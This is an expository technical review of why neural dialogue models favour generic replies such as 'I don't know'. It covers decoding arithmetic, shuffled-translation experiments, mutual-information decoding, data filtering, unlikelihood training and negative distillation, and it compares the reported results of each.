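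Raters hardly noticed the change in Khayrallah and Sedoc's model, even though distinct-2 had risen by three-quarters. On the full data, interest rose from 2.6 to 2.7, against 4.0 for human replies, and coherence rose from 3.5 to 3.8. In a direct comparison on 480 messages, raters preferred the baseline 36.3% of the time and the tuned model 36.5%, and rated the rest as ties. A model can evidently stop favouring "I don't know." and vary its wording more without becoming much more interesting to talk to. The tuned model on filtered data was the most interesting, at 3.3, but it was less coherent than the baseline and had a lower RUQ score than the other tuned model.

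### What small, old models can show

Almost all these measurements come from models that were small even for their time. Li and colleagues' network had four layers each in its encoder and decoder, He and Glass's had one, and Khayrallah and Sedoc's had five and was trained only on a single collection of practice dialogues. Such models contain little information about most subjects, which may partly explain their preference for "I don't know".

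DialoGPT provides limited evidence about how model size affects distinct-n scores. Among the versions that Zhang and colleagues trained from scratch, distinct-2 on Reddit rose from 15.9% at 117 million parameters to 25.6% at 345 million and 29.3% at 762 million, while human replies scored 63.0%. The versions that started from GPT-2 showed no such trend, and without beam search the smallest of them scored highest (39.9%).

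*Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) found the opposite preference in larger language models. It compared a model's average surprisal (the negative of the average log-probability) for two completions of a statement, one vague but correct and the other specific but wrong. A hypothetical pair would be that a scientist was born "in Europe" and, wrongly, "in Lyon". Smaller models preferred the vague completion, but larger ones overwhelmingly preferred the specific one, and this preference grew with model size. The paper suggests that this is because text on the web, such as encyclopedia entries and news, is mostly written to inform.

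This result means the strong preference for generic replies measured between 2015 and 2020 can't be assumed to hold for every model that learns by predicting human text. It doesn't show that large models have stopped giving generic replies in dialogue, because the models were completing factual statements, and a vague but true completion differs from a reply that fits any message.

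## Why the most probable reply tends to be generic

The usual explanation of generic replies comes from Li and colleagues. They pointed out that replies like "I don't know" are relatively frequent in conversation, while each more meaningful alternative is rare. A model that looks for the most probable reply will therefore tend to find a generic one. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

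1. A message has many good replies.
2. One generic reply fits many different messages.
3. Likelihood training teaches the model how often people give each reply.
4. Decoding picks the single most probable reply.

If all four are true, the model will answer message after message with the same few generic sentences.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning For Modeling Chit-Chat Dialog With Discrete Attributes* (2019) describes the first two premises as imbalances in the training data. In a many-to-one imbalance, very similar replies follow several different messages. In a one-to-many imbalance, a generic kind of reply outnumbers the other plausible replies to the same message. The argument depends on both; if messages had many good replies but no generic reply in common, a model that always picked the most probable one would give each message a fixed reply but still give different messages different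 replies.

### The arithmetic

Suppose people answer a certain message with "I don't know" 5% of the time, and otherwise give one of a hundred specific replies, all equally likely. Each specific reply then has a probability of 0.95%, so "I don't know" is more than five times as probable as any other reply. A system that picks the most probable reply will answer "I don't know" every time, although people give a specific reply 95% of the time. If the system instead samples replies according to their probabilities, it will answer "I don't know" 5% of the time, as people do.

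The generic reply doesn't need anything like 5% to win. With K equally likely specific replies, it comes first whenever its share is above

$$\frac{1}{K+1},$$

which is just under 1% for a hundred specific replies and about 0.1% for a thousand. Even the 0.45% share of film-subtitle sentences that contain "I don't know" would be enough to win against 222 or more equally likely alternatives.

The specific replies needn't be equally likely, as long as none is more probable than the generic one. This condition is fairly easy to meet because the model assigns probabilities to exact strings of words, not to meanings. Suppose 40% of people answer "What are you doing?" by saying they are going home, using fifty wordings with a probability of 0.8% each, and 5% answer "I don't know". Then "I don't know" is more probable than any of the fifty wordings, although going home is eight times as common an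 answer. Generic replies also have variants, such as "I have no idea", but probably fewer, since they are short and conventional.

Length works in a similar way. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) illustrates this with strings made of only the letters a and b. If ten-letter strings were together a hundred times as common as the empty string, each one would still be about ten times less probable than the empty string, because there are 1,024 of them. A model's typical output can therefore be long even though its most probable output is very short.

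### Whether training or decoding is at fault

The model in the 5% example has made no mistake, since its probabilities match what people say. Likelihood training would also have steered it there. If people give reply r with probability p(r) and the model gives it q(r), the average training loss for the message is

$$-\sum_r p(r)\log q(r),$$

and this is smallest when q equals p. In the example the smallest loss is 4.57 (with natural logarithms). A model that gave "I don't know" a probability of 50% and shared the rest equally among the specific replies would have a loss of 5.07. The likelihood objective penalises a model for exaggerating the generic reply.

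Much of the literature still attributes generic replies to the training objective. *Adversarial Bootstrapping for Dialogue Model Training* (2019) calls likelihood training the primary factor behind them. *Neural Conversation Models and How to Rein Them in* (2023), a survey, argues that an objective that considers only one true next word cannot capture the diversity of conversation. But over millions of examples, a model sees many different next words and can learn their proportions.

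Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018) tested this on translation in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*. They chose ten words in the target language, replaced each occurrence in the training data with one of two new words at a fixed rate, then trained a new model. When they sampled translations, the two new words appeared at close to the rates in the data. Beam search overused the more common word. They also found one English sentence that occurred nearly 800 times in the training data with 36 different French translations, and the model's probabilities for those translations matched their frequencies rather well.

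The match was worse for whole sentences. Two people's French translations of the same sentence had an average BLEU score of 44.5 against each other, but two translations sampled from the model scored 28.6. The model spread its probability over too many sentences, leaving too little for each good one. If dialogue models have the same fault, it would lower the probability of specific replies and make it easier for a stock phrase to be the most probable reply.

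Premise 4 therefore matters at least as much as the training objective. *Mode recovery in neural autoregressive sequence modeling* (2021) treats learning and decoding as separate stages that can each go wrong, and decoding can go wrong even when learning is perfect. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, work through the general case. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally good translations, but a small share of the training examples contain one of 10 bad outputs instead. A perfectly trained model's most probable output will still be a good translation if the share of bad examples is below a third. A scientific paper might have 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts. With the same 10 bad outputs, the share of bad examples would then have to be below about 8 in 10³⁰. If even one example in a trillion were bad, a perfect model's most probable output would be bad, although sampling from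 the model would produce a bad output only about once in a trillion attempts.

Yoshida and colleagues also looked for the most probable output of real models with an exact search, which is guaranteed to find it. That output was empty for 57.7% of sentences with a Chinese–English translation model, and for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts with LLaMA-7B, a general-purpose language model. For a headline about a bomb that killed four people in Thailand, the translation model gave the empty output a probability of about 1 in 2,700 and the best twelve-token translation about 1 in 15,000. Non-empty outputs together had nearly all of the probability, but it was split among so many that none was as probable as the empty one. When LLaMA-7B's most probable output wasn't empty, the prompt was usually a factual question with a single answer, which is consistent with the argument.

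These results are only an analogy for dialogue, because an empty translation is an error, whereas "I don't know" is a reply people really give. But the arithmetic is the same, and it also means that a perfect model could score "I don't know." above the human reply and so do badly on Khayrallah and Sedoc's Relative Utterance Quantity test.

Li and colleagues' remedy fits this reading. They propose maximum mutual information as a new objective function, but they trained their models by maximum likelihood as usual and applied the new objective only when choosing a reply.

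### Shuffled translations

Translation models use the same kind of network as dialogue models, but their output isn't generic. Wei, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Neural Dialog Systems Generate Short and Meaningless Replies?*, suspected that the difference came from the data. All translations of a sentence mean about the same thing, whereas "What are you going to do?" could have answers as different as "having lunch" and "sleeping".

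To test this, they tried to make translation data resemble dialogue. They took 5.8 million English–German sentence pairs and shuffled the German sentences among some of the pairs, so that each English sentence in those pairs came with a random German one. They trained the same network on data with none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the pairs shuffled, and on 221,000 pairs of lines from film dialogue.

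In the table, word rarity is the average negative logarithm of how often the output's words occur in the training data, so a lower figure means more common words. Word entropy is the Shannon entropy of the words in the output.

| Training data | Length, % of human text | Word rarity | Word entropy | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 81.3 | 8.08 | 7.92 | 1.84 |
| Translation, no shuffling | 98.9 | 11.1 | 9.98 | 27.2 |
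| 25% shuffled | 97.9 | 10.9 | 9.81 | 24.4 |
| 50% shuffled | 96.6 | 10.8 | 9.66 | 21.1 |
| 75% shuffled | 92.6 | 10.6 | 9.39 | 17.2 |
| 100% shuffled | 74.0 | 9.34 | 4.46 | 0.02 |

As Wei and colleagues shuffled more pairs, the translations became shorter and their words more common. Dialogue output was also shorter and used more common words than human replies, which had a word rarity of 8.79 and an entropy of 8.91. Wei and colleagues concluded that the many plausible replies to a message could be one cause of short and meaningless output. They acknowledged that translation data can't reproduce dialogue exactly.

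The experiment is weaker evidence for premises 1 and 2 than it appears, because shuffling adds wrong translations rather than more good ones. A shuffled pair only makes the English sentence less informative about the German one. When half of the pairs are shuffled, correct translations still make up about half of the training examples for a given kind of sentence, and the other half is scattered over millions of unrelated sentences. No unrelated sentence is likely to be more probable than the right translation, so by the four-premise argument, the most probable output should change little. This is roughly what happened. Even with three-quarters of the pairs shuffled, the output was 92.6% of the reference length, much closer to ordinary translation than to dialogue.

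The large change came only when all the pairs were shuffled, so that the English sentence carried no information about the sentence paired with it. If the entropies are in bits, the output's entropy of 4.46 is that of a text using 22 words equally often, so the model was probably giving almost the same output to every sentence. Film dialogue differs from the shuffled data because its replies do depend on the messages. The result fits the idea that a model falls back on common words when its input carries little information, which is a different explanation from a message having many good replies.

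The translation model also had about 26 times as much training data as the dialogue model, and its text came from a different genre. Either difference could partly explain the gap between 81% and 99%. The shuffled versions all contain the same sentences, so neither difference affects the comparison among them.

Earlier researchers had found that translation networks encode how far into a sentence they are, so Wei and colleagues tested how well a linear regression could recover the position from the decoder's internal numbers. The R² was 0.87 for ordinary translation, 0.17 for dialogue and between 0.62 and 0.72 for partly shuffled data. It rose to 0.85 for fully shuffled data, which didn't fit their account, and they had no good explanation. Position may simply be easy to recover from a model that keeps producing the same sentence.

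### Shortened sentences and grammar correction

In a later experiment, *A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition* (Riley and Chiang, 2022) varied how many answers fit an input without pairing it with wrong ones. Riley and Chiang trained translation models on transcripts of TED talks, cutting each German or Chinese sentence to its first 90%, 80% and so on down to nothing. They kept the network the same and left the English translation whole. More answers fit as the source gets shorter, because a translation of any sentence that starts with the remaining words counts as a good answer.

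As the source got shorter, beam search produced shorter output that repeated itself more within each sentence, while greedy search produced output that was much too long. Riley and Chiang also remark that the sentences became "increasingly boring". This is an impression, not a measurement, but their examples support it. One sentence is about Peter Skillman introducing a design challenge at TED. With 80% of the source, the output still mentioned Skillman and a design competition. With 30%, it ended with "I'm going to tell you a little bit about this". With no source at all, the model translated every sentence as "And I said, 'Well, I'm going to show you a little bit.'"

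Riley and Chiang drew 1,000 random samples for each sentence. However short the source was, the samples repeated themselves about as much as the human translations did and were almost the right length. The fault was therefore in the most probable outputs and not in the model's probabilities as a whole, as premise 4 would suggest. Shortening a sentence also removes information, so this experiment can't separate the effect of many answers fitting from the effect of the input giving little information any better than Wei and colleagues' could. In conversation the two usually occur together, since a short message such as "What are you doing?" allows many replies because it gives so little information.

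Grammar correction is the opposite case, because an ungrammatical sentence has only a few good corrections. Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022), in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, used the same network design for correction and translation. On average, their correction model gave its most probable output about 40% of the probability. Wider beams, which get closer to the most probable output, didn't reduce the quality of corrections, but translation quality peaked at a beam size of 4 and then fell sharply. Neither Stahlberg and colleagues nor Riley and Chiang tested dialogue, but conversation is even more open-ended than translation, so the most probable output should be an even poorer choice there.

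### Choosing words and ordering them

Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Neural Response Generation Models Prefer Universal Replies?*, tried to derive the preference for generic replies from the training loss itself. They split the loss for a reply y to a message x into two parts:

$$-\log p(y \mid x) = -\log p(S(y) \mid x) - \log p(y \mid S(y), x)$$

Here S(y) is the unordered set of words in the reply. The first part is the loss for choosing the right words, and the second is the loss for putting them in the right order. This step is exact because the reply determines its own set of words.

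For word choice, Wu and colleagues assume that a message has K acceptable replies and that, given the message, each word occurs independently of the others. The best model then gives each word a probability that matches its frequency across the K replies. One of their examples is the message "I would add Metropolis to the list." Its replies praise the film, mention its director or ask whether it is based on a book. "I" and "film" recur in these replies, while "director" and "background" each occur once, so the common words get the highest probabilities. Wu and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the word-choice probability that is proportional to 1/K, so a message with more acceptable replies is harder to learn. In translation K is close to 1, because nearly all the candidate translations use the same words.

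For word order, they use Bayes' rule to rewrite the second part:

$$\log p(y \mid S(y), x) = \log p(y \mid S(y)) + \log \frac{p(x \mid y)}{p(x \mid S(y))}$$

The first term on the right measures how natural the word order is, and only the second term includes the message. After several approximations, Wu and colleagues arrive at an expression for specific replies that depends mainly on the first term. They conclude that a model learns to arrange words grammatically, with little influence from the message.

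The approximations require strong assumptions:

- Word frequencies follow Zipf's law, so that the word at rank i in the frequency table makes up about 0.1/i of all words.
- A generic reply consists entirely of very common words, roughly the top thousand or more.
- The number of messages that a generic reply fits grows in proportion to the size of the dataset.
- Every informative message has K replies, and every specific reply answers K messages.

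Words in a reply are not independent, since "know" is far more likely in a reply that contains "don't". A reply made up of common words also isn't necessarily generic. "I'm going home" contains only common words but is a specific answer. One of the proofs also contains an error. By its bound, a reply of T words contains at least T ln(t + 1) words from the t most common. For t = 1,000, that is nearly seven times the length of the reply, so the proof is probably missing a factor of 0.1. The derivation helps explain why common words get high probabilities, but it can't establish how often a whole generic sentence is the most probable reply.

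Wu and colleagues' own data, about six million message–reply pairs from the Chinese social network Douban, are less extreme than the theory. Only 30% of the messages had more than one reply, and the average reply occurred 1.33 times, though a few replies could still be very common. Because most messages had only one reply, a model has to learn what people might say by generalising from similar messages.

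They also argue that the problem comes from training rather than from the search for a reply, because changing the training objective improved replies more than MMI did. This doesn't follow, because a new objective can also improve replies by compensating for the decoding method. In the 5% example, training could push the probability of "I don't know" below 0.95%, and the system would then stop saying it, even though the model had become less accurate about what people say.

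### Other proposed causes

*Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?* (Jiang and de Rijke, 2018) reviews three existing explanations and adds a fourth, over-confidence. The table gives the remedy for each explanation and what we should see if the explanation is right.

| Proposed cause | Remedy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Too little variability in the model | Give the decoder a random signal for each reply | Randomness alone makes replies more varied |
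| The wrong objective | Choose replies by mutual information | The same trained model gives specific replies under a different criterion |
| A weak signal from the message | Make the decoder use more of the message | Generic replies become rarer when the model has more information and uses it |
| Over-confidence | Penalise confident word predictions in training | The model gives generic replies more probability than people do, so even samples contain too many |

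The first two explanations are compatible with the four-premise argument. Researchers added variability by training models with an extra variable whose value is drawn at random for each reply. Jiang and de Rijke object that the variety comes from the random draw and that the underlying model is no better. But the underlying model in the 5% example needs no improvement. The objective they refer to is the rule of choosing the most probable reply, which is premise 4.

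A weak signal from the message could make generic replies more common in two ways. The decoder may lose track of the message as the reply gets longer, because each new word depends more on the words before it. The message may also contain too little information. If a more informative context ruled out 90 of the hundred specific replies and "I don't know" kept its 5%, the remaining ten would have 9.5% each and all of them would beat it. Serban and colleagues similarly expected longer contexts to help. They also suggested that with too little data a model may learn only the most frequent replies, and that punctuation and pronouns dominate training because every token counts equally.

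Jiang and de Rijke describe strengthening a weak signal by giving the decoder several attention "heads". Attention lets the decoder look back at individual words of the message, and having several heads lets it focus on different aspects of the message. Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Neural Response Diversity with Frequency-Aware Cross-Entropy Loss*, found little benefit from this. With five heads, distinct-2 rose from 8.6% to 9.5% on film subtitles and fell from 17.7% to 17.0% on Twitter. Most of the attention went to the first few words of the input, so the extra heads may not have strengthened the signal at all.

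### The case for over-confidence

Over-confidence is the only one of the four explanations in which the model gives common words too much probability. Jiang and de Rijke plotted a model's word probabilities as it replied to a single message, and found that the top probability kept rising with each word. They call this a "snowball effect", in which a poor early choice distorts everything after it. But rising confidence is normal in a good model too, because the next word is easier to guess after "I don't" than at the start of the sentence.

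Jiang and colleagues later reported that "i" was the first word of 14% of the replies in the training data but of 72% to 74% of the model's replies. They took this as a sign that the model had overfitted to frequent opening words, but their use of greedy search could equally explain it. Under greedy search, a model that correctly gave "i" a 14% probability as the first word after every message, and every other word a lower probability, would start all of its replies with "i". Sampling replies and counting how many start with "i" would show which explanation is right.

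Two groups directly tested label smoothing and a confidence penalty as remedies for over-confidence. Khayrallah and Sedoc's tuning also used label smoothing. The confidence penalty penalizes word predictions with low entropy. The table gives distinct-2 scores, all with greedy search. Only scores in the same column are comparable.

| | DailyDialog (Wang and colleagues) | Film subtitles (Wang and colleagues) | Film subtitles (Jiang and colleagues) | Twitter (Jiang and colleagues) |
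|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 9.4% | 9.9% | 8.6% | 17.7% |
| Ordinary training, continued in smaller batches | – | – | 14.2% | 17.5% |
| Label smoothing | 8.8% | 13.1% | – | – |
| Confidence penalty | 12.9% | 12.7% | 15.6% | 18.2% |

The confidence penalty raised the score in every column. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, though, the penalised model had also had extra training in smaller batches, which accounts for most of the gain on film subtitles. Label smoothing raised the score on one dataset and lowered it on the other. Riley and Chiang found that label smoothing made their translation models' probabilities much more spread out but had almost no effect on the length or repetitiveness of beam-search output.

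Label smoothing reduces every word's probability by the same fraction and then adds the same small amount to each, so the most probable word stays the most probable. A confidence penalty also leaves the order of the words unchanged. If a model learned its smoothed or penalised targets perfectly, greedy search would produce the same replies as before. The gains in the table must therefore come from how these methods change what an imperfect network learns.

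Wang and colleagues got much higher scores, 23.5% on DailyDialog and 22.9% on film subtitles, but their method does more than flatten the probabilities. It sets the amount of smoothing for each word according to the model's current confidence, and gives the spare probability to words that a second, small decoder rates as plausible in that position. Because this decoder uses the words on both sides of the position, it also gives the model information about which alternatives fit. The higher scores are therefore not clean evidence that over-confidence caused the generic replies.

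## What changing the objective, the data and the decoding did

Each explanation of generic replies implies a different fix. If the cause is searching for the single most probable reply, the same trained model should do better with a different decoding rule. If the cause is generic replies in the training data, removing them should help. If likelihood training itself gives generic replies too much probability, a different training objective should help, and random samples from a likelihood-trained model should still contain too many generic replies. Researchers tried all of these remedies between 2015 and 2022, but they often changed more than one thing at a time.

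### Choosing replies by mutual information

Li and colleagues borrowed maximum mutual information (MMI) from speech recognition. Write S for the message and T for the reply. Ordinary decoding looks for the reply with the highest log p(T|S). MMI measures how much more probable the reply is after this message than in general:

$$\log \frac{p(S,T)}{p(S)\,p(T)} = \log p(T \mid S) - \log p(T)$$

Here p(T) is the reply's probability regardless of the message, which a language model that never sees the message can estimate. A reply that is equally common after every message scores zero. Li and colleagues added a weight λ that sets how heavily to penalise common replies:

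$$\text{score}(T) = \log p(T \mid S) - \lambda \log p(T)$$

The table shows this calculation for three invented replies. The first two have the probabilities from the earlier example, in which people say "I don't know" 5% of the time and give each specific reply 0.95% of the time. The highest score in each column is in bold.

| Reply | Probability after this message | Probability in general | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 0.5 | Score, λ = 1 |
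|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0.05 | 0.05 | **−3.00** | −1.50 | 0.00 |
| Specific | 0.0095 | 0.0001 | −4.66 | **−0.05** | 4.55 |
| Gibberish | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹² | −20.72 | −6.91 | **6.91** |

With λ at 0, this is ordinary decoding, and the generic reply scores highest. With λ at 1, the gibberish scores highest because it is a thousand times as probable after this message as elsewhere, even though nobody would say it in either case. A garbled string that repeats a word from the message could have such a ratio. The specific reply scores highest for any λ between about 0.27 and 0.87. Li and colleagues reasoned that any λ below 1 should in theory keep ungrammatical replies out, but in this example the gibberish still scores highest at 0.9. In practice, they found that the model tended to pick ungrammatical replies.

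The criterion also has a reversed form. Bayes' theorem gives log p(T) = log p(T|S) + log p(S) − log p(S|T), and putting this into the score turns it into

$$(1-\lambda)\log p(T \mid S) + \lambda \log p(S \mid T) - \lambda \log p(S).$$

The last term is the same for every reply, so the system can ignore it. The new quantity, p(S|T), is the probability of the message given the reply. If the example message accounts for one in 10,000 messages, p(S|T) is 0.0001 for the generic reply, which gives no clue to the message, and 0.0095 for the specific reply.

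The two forms are mathematically equivalent, but they lead to different systems. MMI-antiLM uses the first form and subtracts the reply's general probability word by word as beam search builds it. To limit ungrammatical output, Li and colleagues penalized only the first few words, reasoning that these largely determine the rest and having seen garbled text mostly towards the end. MMI-bidi uses the reversed form. Because p(S|T) can only be computed for a complete reply, the system first generates a long list of candidates by ordinary beam search, then reranks them with a second network trained on the same pairs with message and reply swapped. Both versions also reward longer replies.

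Li and colleagues used MMI only when choosing replies, because they found it difficult to build into training and wanted to adjust λ without retraining the network. The likelihood-trained model therefore stayed the same, which makes their experiment a fairly clean test of the rule for choosing replies.

| | BLEU | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, beam search | 4.31 | 0.023 | 0.107 |
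| Twitter, greedy search | 4.51 | 0.032 | 0.148 |
| Twitter, MMI-antiLM | 4.86 | 0.033 | 0.175 |
| Twitter, MMI-bidi | 5.22 | 0.051 | 0.270 |
| Film subtitles, beam search | 1.28 | 0.0056 | 0.0136 |
| Film subtitles, MMI-antiLM | 1.74 | 0.0184 | 0.066 |
| Film subtitles, MMI-bidi | 1.44 | 0.0103 | 0.0303 |

On Twitter, MMI-bidi raised distinct-2 to two and a half times the baseline, and on subtitles MMI-antiLM raised it nearly fivefold. Even greedy search raised it by 38% on Twitter. Li and colleagues attribute this to search errors, saying that a cruder search misses the most probable reply more often. We would expect this if the most probable replies are the generic ones. MMI-bidi did less well on subtitles because it can only rerank the candidates from beam search, which were all dull there.

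Human judges saw a much smaller difference. MMI-bidi's margin was 0.11 over the beam-search baseline (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.14) and 0.08 over greedy search. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, a margin of 0.11 means that MMI-bidi won 11 more of every hundred comparisons than it lost. The judges were told to prefer specific replies, which favoured MMI because it selects for them. The published replies vary in quality. Asked "How much time do you have here?", the subtitle baseline answered "I don't know." and MMI-antiLM answered "Not long enough. Sorry, sir." But MMI-antiLM answered "I'm losing my grip." with "I'm the only one in the world."

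He and Glass had mixed results with MMI-antiLM on their own models. The share of the most common reply fell from 20% to 3.6% on film subtitles and from 37.4% to 23% on telephone calls. On the Ubuntu support chat they found no setting that beat the baseline. Settings that worked on one dataset failed on another, and many of them produced ungrammatical replies.

Khayrallah and Sedoc argue that MMI-bidi promotes relevance rather than diversity, despite the title of the paper that introduced it, because it scores how well the reply predicts the message. The formula supports this, since a system that always gave the same on-topic reply to a given message would do well under MMI however often someone repeated the message. Across different messages, though, relevance and variety go together, because a reply that identifies its message can't also suit 2,000 others. The pooled distinct-n score measures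 variety across messages, so the objection bears more on what to call the improvement than on the evidence for it.

### Deleting generic replies from the data

Csaky and colleagues left the model and the decoding alone and cleaned the training data. For each reply t, their method lists all the messages that it follows in the data and computes the entropy of that list:

$$H(t) = -\sum_i p(s_i \mid t)\log_2 p(s_i \mid t)$$

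Here p(sᵢ|t) is the share of the reply's occurrences that follow message sᵢ. A reply that occurs once has an entropy of 0 bits, one that follows two different messages once each has 1 bit, and one that follows eight once each has 3 bits. The method also computes an entropy for each message from the replies that follow it, so "What did you do today?" should get a high entropy and "What color is the sky?" a low one.

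The filter then deletes pairs above an entropy threshold, which was 1 bit on DailyDialog. Filtering by the entropy of the reply deleted 7.0% of the pairs, filtering by the entropy of the message deleted 5.6%, and deleting a pair if either was above the threshold removed 12.2%. About 87% of the utterances had an entropy of zero, so the filter could not remove most of the data.

The method detects only exact repeats, so "hi craig ! how are you ?" and "hi jack ! how are you doing" count as different utterances, and each may look rare. Csaky and colleagues tried to fix this by first grouping sentences with similar embeddings, but the groups were noisy and the results were worse.

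Filtering by reply worked best. On DailyDialog the filtered model beat the unfiltered one on 16 of 17 automatic scores. The exception was distinct-1, which fell from 0.0290 to 0.0266, and distinct-2 hardly moved (0.149 to 0.150). But the average reply grew from 8.6 to 10.9 words, and multiplying the scores by these lengths shows that the filtered model used about 16% more different words and 28% more different word pairs. The unfiltered model would also have used more of both if it had written 27% more text, so these scores can't separate the gain in variety from the effect of length.

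The other datasets give less support. On the Cornell film scripts, the stricter filter raised distinct-2 from 0.001 to 0.0077, but human replies scored 0.31. On Twitter, both versions of the filter lowered the score, from 0.0062 to 0.0034 with one and 0.0046 with the other.

Khayrallah and Sedoc ran a human evaluation, which Csaky and colleagues did not. Filtering alone made replies slightly more interesting but less coherent in the raters' judgment, and lowered fluency from 4.8 to 4.4 out of 5. In direct comparisons, raters preferred the models trained on unfiltered data.

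After filtering, the untuned model still scored "I don't know." above the human reply on most of its training messages. A sentence that common should easily exceed the threshold, so the filter should have deleted nearly every pair with it as the reply. The network probably learned the phrase from longer sentences that begin with the same words and occur only once. If so, deleting exact copies can't stop the model from learning a generic reply, and a filter strict enough to catch every variant would also delete many good replies.

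### Penalising words during training

Likelihood training raises the probability of the word that a person actually used. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, added a second term that lowers the probability of unwanted words. At each step the loss is

$$-\log p(x) - \alpha \sum_{c \in C} \log\big(1 - p(c)\big)$$

where x is the person's word, C is a list of unwanted words and α sets the strength of the penalty. An unwanted word with a probability of 0.01 adds only 0.01 to the sum, but one with a probability of 0.9 adds 2.3, so the penalty falls mostly on words that the model was likely to produce.

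Welleck and colleagues penalized words from two kinds of list. The first contains every word that has already appeared in the passage, except the correct next word. For the second, the model writes its own continuation, and the list contains each word of that continuation that belongs to a run of words the model had already written. They trained a model either in the ordinary way or with the first list, then gave it 1,500 further updates, about half of which used the second.

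The task was to continue Wikipedia articles, where models typically fail by getting stuck in a loop. Given a sentence that listed the languages in a song, the ordinary model repeated "Portuguese" until it reached the length limit. The repetition score in the next table is one minus distinct-4, computed within each continuation and then averaged. All the continuations were 100 words long, so their counts of different words are comparable. The model generated its output with beam search.

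| Training | Repeated four-word runs | Different words in all continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 52.3% | 9,500 |
| With the first list | 33.6% | 11,700 |
| With the second list | 1.9% | 18,300 |
| With both lists | 1.3% | 19,100 |
| Human text | 0.6% | 19,800 |

The model's ability to predict real text barely changed, with perplexity rising from 25.6 to 26.7. Crowd workers preferred continuations from the model trained with both lists to those from the likelihood model in 82% of comparisons. When the likelihood model used nucleus sampling (described below) instead of beam search, they preferred the new model in 59% of comparisons, which wasn't a statistically significant preference. A small group of language researchers preferred the new model to the likelihood model with nucleus sampling 83% of the time.

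Welleck and colleagues conclude that "the likelihood objective itself is at fault", for two reasons. Likelihood training fits the whole range of probabilities and puts little emphasis on which word ranks first, though greedy and beam search depend on that ranking. It also trains the model to predict one word at a time, so small errors can build up as the model writes.

Some of their evidence doesn't distinguish a bad model from a bad way of choosing its output. They took the model's most probable next word at every position in a test text and got 11,800 different words, compared with 19,800 in the text itself. A perfect model would also give fewer different words than the text, because the most probable word is often a common one even where people use many rarer words.

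Better output after a change of objective does not show that the old probabilities were wrong, either. Suppose that in a given context people repeat an earlier word 60% of the time and otherwise use one particular new word. Likelihood training moves the model toward a probability of 0.6 for the repeat, which is correct. If unlikelihood training has the repeated word on its list of penalized words and α is 1, the loss is lowest at 0.6 / (0.6 + 2 × 0.4), or 0.43. Greedy search now picks the new word, although the model has become less accurate. Unlikelihood training could therefore be correcting for greedy and beam search by changing the model's parameters.

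Unlike a loop, a generic reply such as "I don't know" repeats nothing within itself, so researchers have to penalise words or phrases that the model uses more often than people do. *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) did this on ConvAI2, a collection of conversations between strangers getting to know each other. A higher α moved more probability from frequent words to rare ones, and human raters significantly preferred the resulting replies to those of the likelihood baseline.

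### Penalising whole replies

He and Glass penalised complete sentences, a method they call negative training. They had a trained model reply to each training message by greedy search, and checked how often the same sentence had come up in the last 200 batches, or about 12,800 replies. If its share exceeded a threshold, such as 1%, one update lowered the probability of that sentence as a reply to that message, and another raised the probability of the human reply in the usual way.

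The table shows the results with the lowest threshold on each dataset, 0.1% for Ubuntu and the subtitles and 1% for the telephone calls.

| | Ubuntu | Telephone calls | Film subtitles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common reply, before | 4.4% | 37.4% | 20% |
| Most common reply, after | 1.3% | 9.8% | 0.6% |
| Most common reply, human | 1.1% | 10.0% | 0.47% |
| Entropy of word pairs, before | 5.33 | 2.71 | 4.22 |
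| Entropy of word pairs, after | 6.44 | 5.48 | 6.90 |
| Entropy of word pairs, human | 10.09 | 8.61 | 9.66 |

The top reply's share fell almost to the human level, but entropy closed only a quarter to a half of the gap to human replies. This suggests that the model replaced one overused reply with a somewhat larger set of overused replies. On the subtitles, MMI reached a higher entropy (7.63), but its top reply was more common (3.6%).

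Negative training had side effects. Every penalised sentence ends with the end-of-sentence symbol, so the model learned to avoid that symbol and began to produce long, ungrammatical replies. He and Glass reduced the penalty on the symbol to a tenth, since removing the penalty entirely made replies extremely short. Some of the new replies had nothing to do with the message. In the telephone call about cats, the model answered "now these are long haired" with "i do n't know" before negative training and with "i 've been in a very very good shape" after it.

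Four people compared the replies before and after negative training, on 300 messages from each dataset. They preferred the new replies on the telephone calls (36.4% to 18.3%, with the rest tied) and on Ubuntu (21.3% to 14.0%). On the subtitles they preferred the new replies by 22.6% to 19.0%. That gap is about 11 replies out of 300 and could easily be chance, although He and Glass describe the margin as significant on all three datasets.

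Li, Feng and colleagues point out that a generic reply can escape this penalty if the exact sentence is rare. They also saw replies that added a meaningless, unusual ending to a generic phrase, which kept them below the threshold. Their method, negative distillation, replaces the count of sentences with a second model that is bad on purpose. It uses Csaky and colleagues' entropy measure in reverse:

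1. Rank all training pairs by the entropy of the reply and keep the top half, which is rich in generic replies.
2. Train a model, the "negative teacher", on this half alone. It learns to give a generic reply to any message.
3. Train the real model on all the data by likelihood, with an added penalty for giving high probability to the words that the teacher considers probable.

The penalty has the same form as the unlikelihood term, but it covers the whole vocabulary and weights each word by its probability under the teacher. The method also pushes the two networks' internal representations apart. The penalty's weight rises and then falls during training, so the student learns to produce replies before it learns which ones to avoid.

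Li, Feng and colleagues compared the methods on DailyDialog with greedy search:

| | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.89% | 3.13% | 0.395 |
| Negative training | 0.59% | 2.93% | 0.183 |
| Unlikelihood training | 0.62% | 3.19% | 0.187 |
| Negative distillation | 1.45% | 6.78% | 0.388 |

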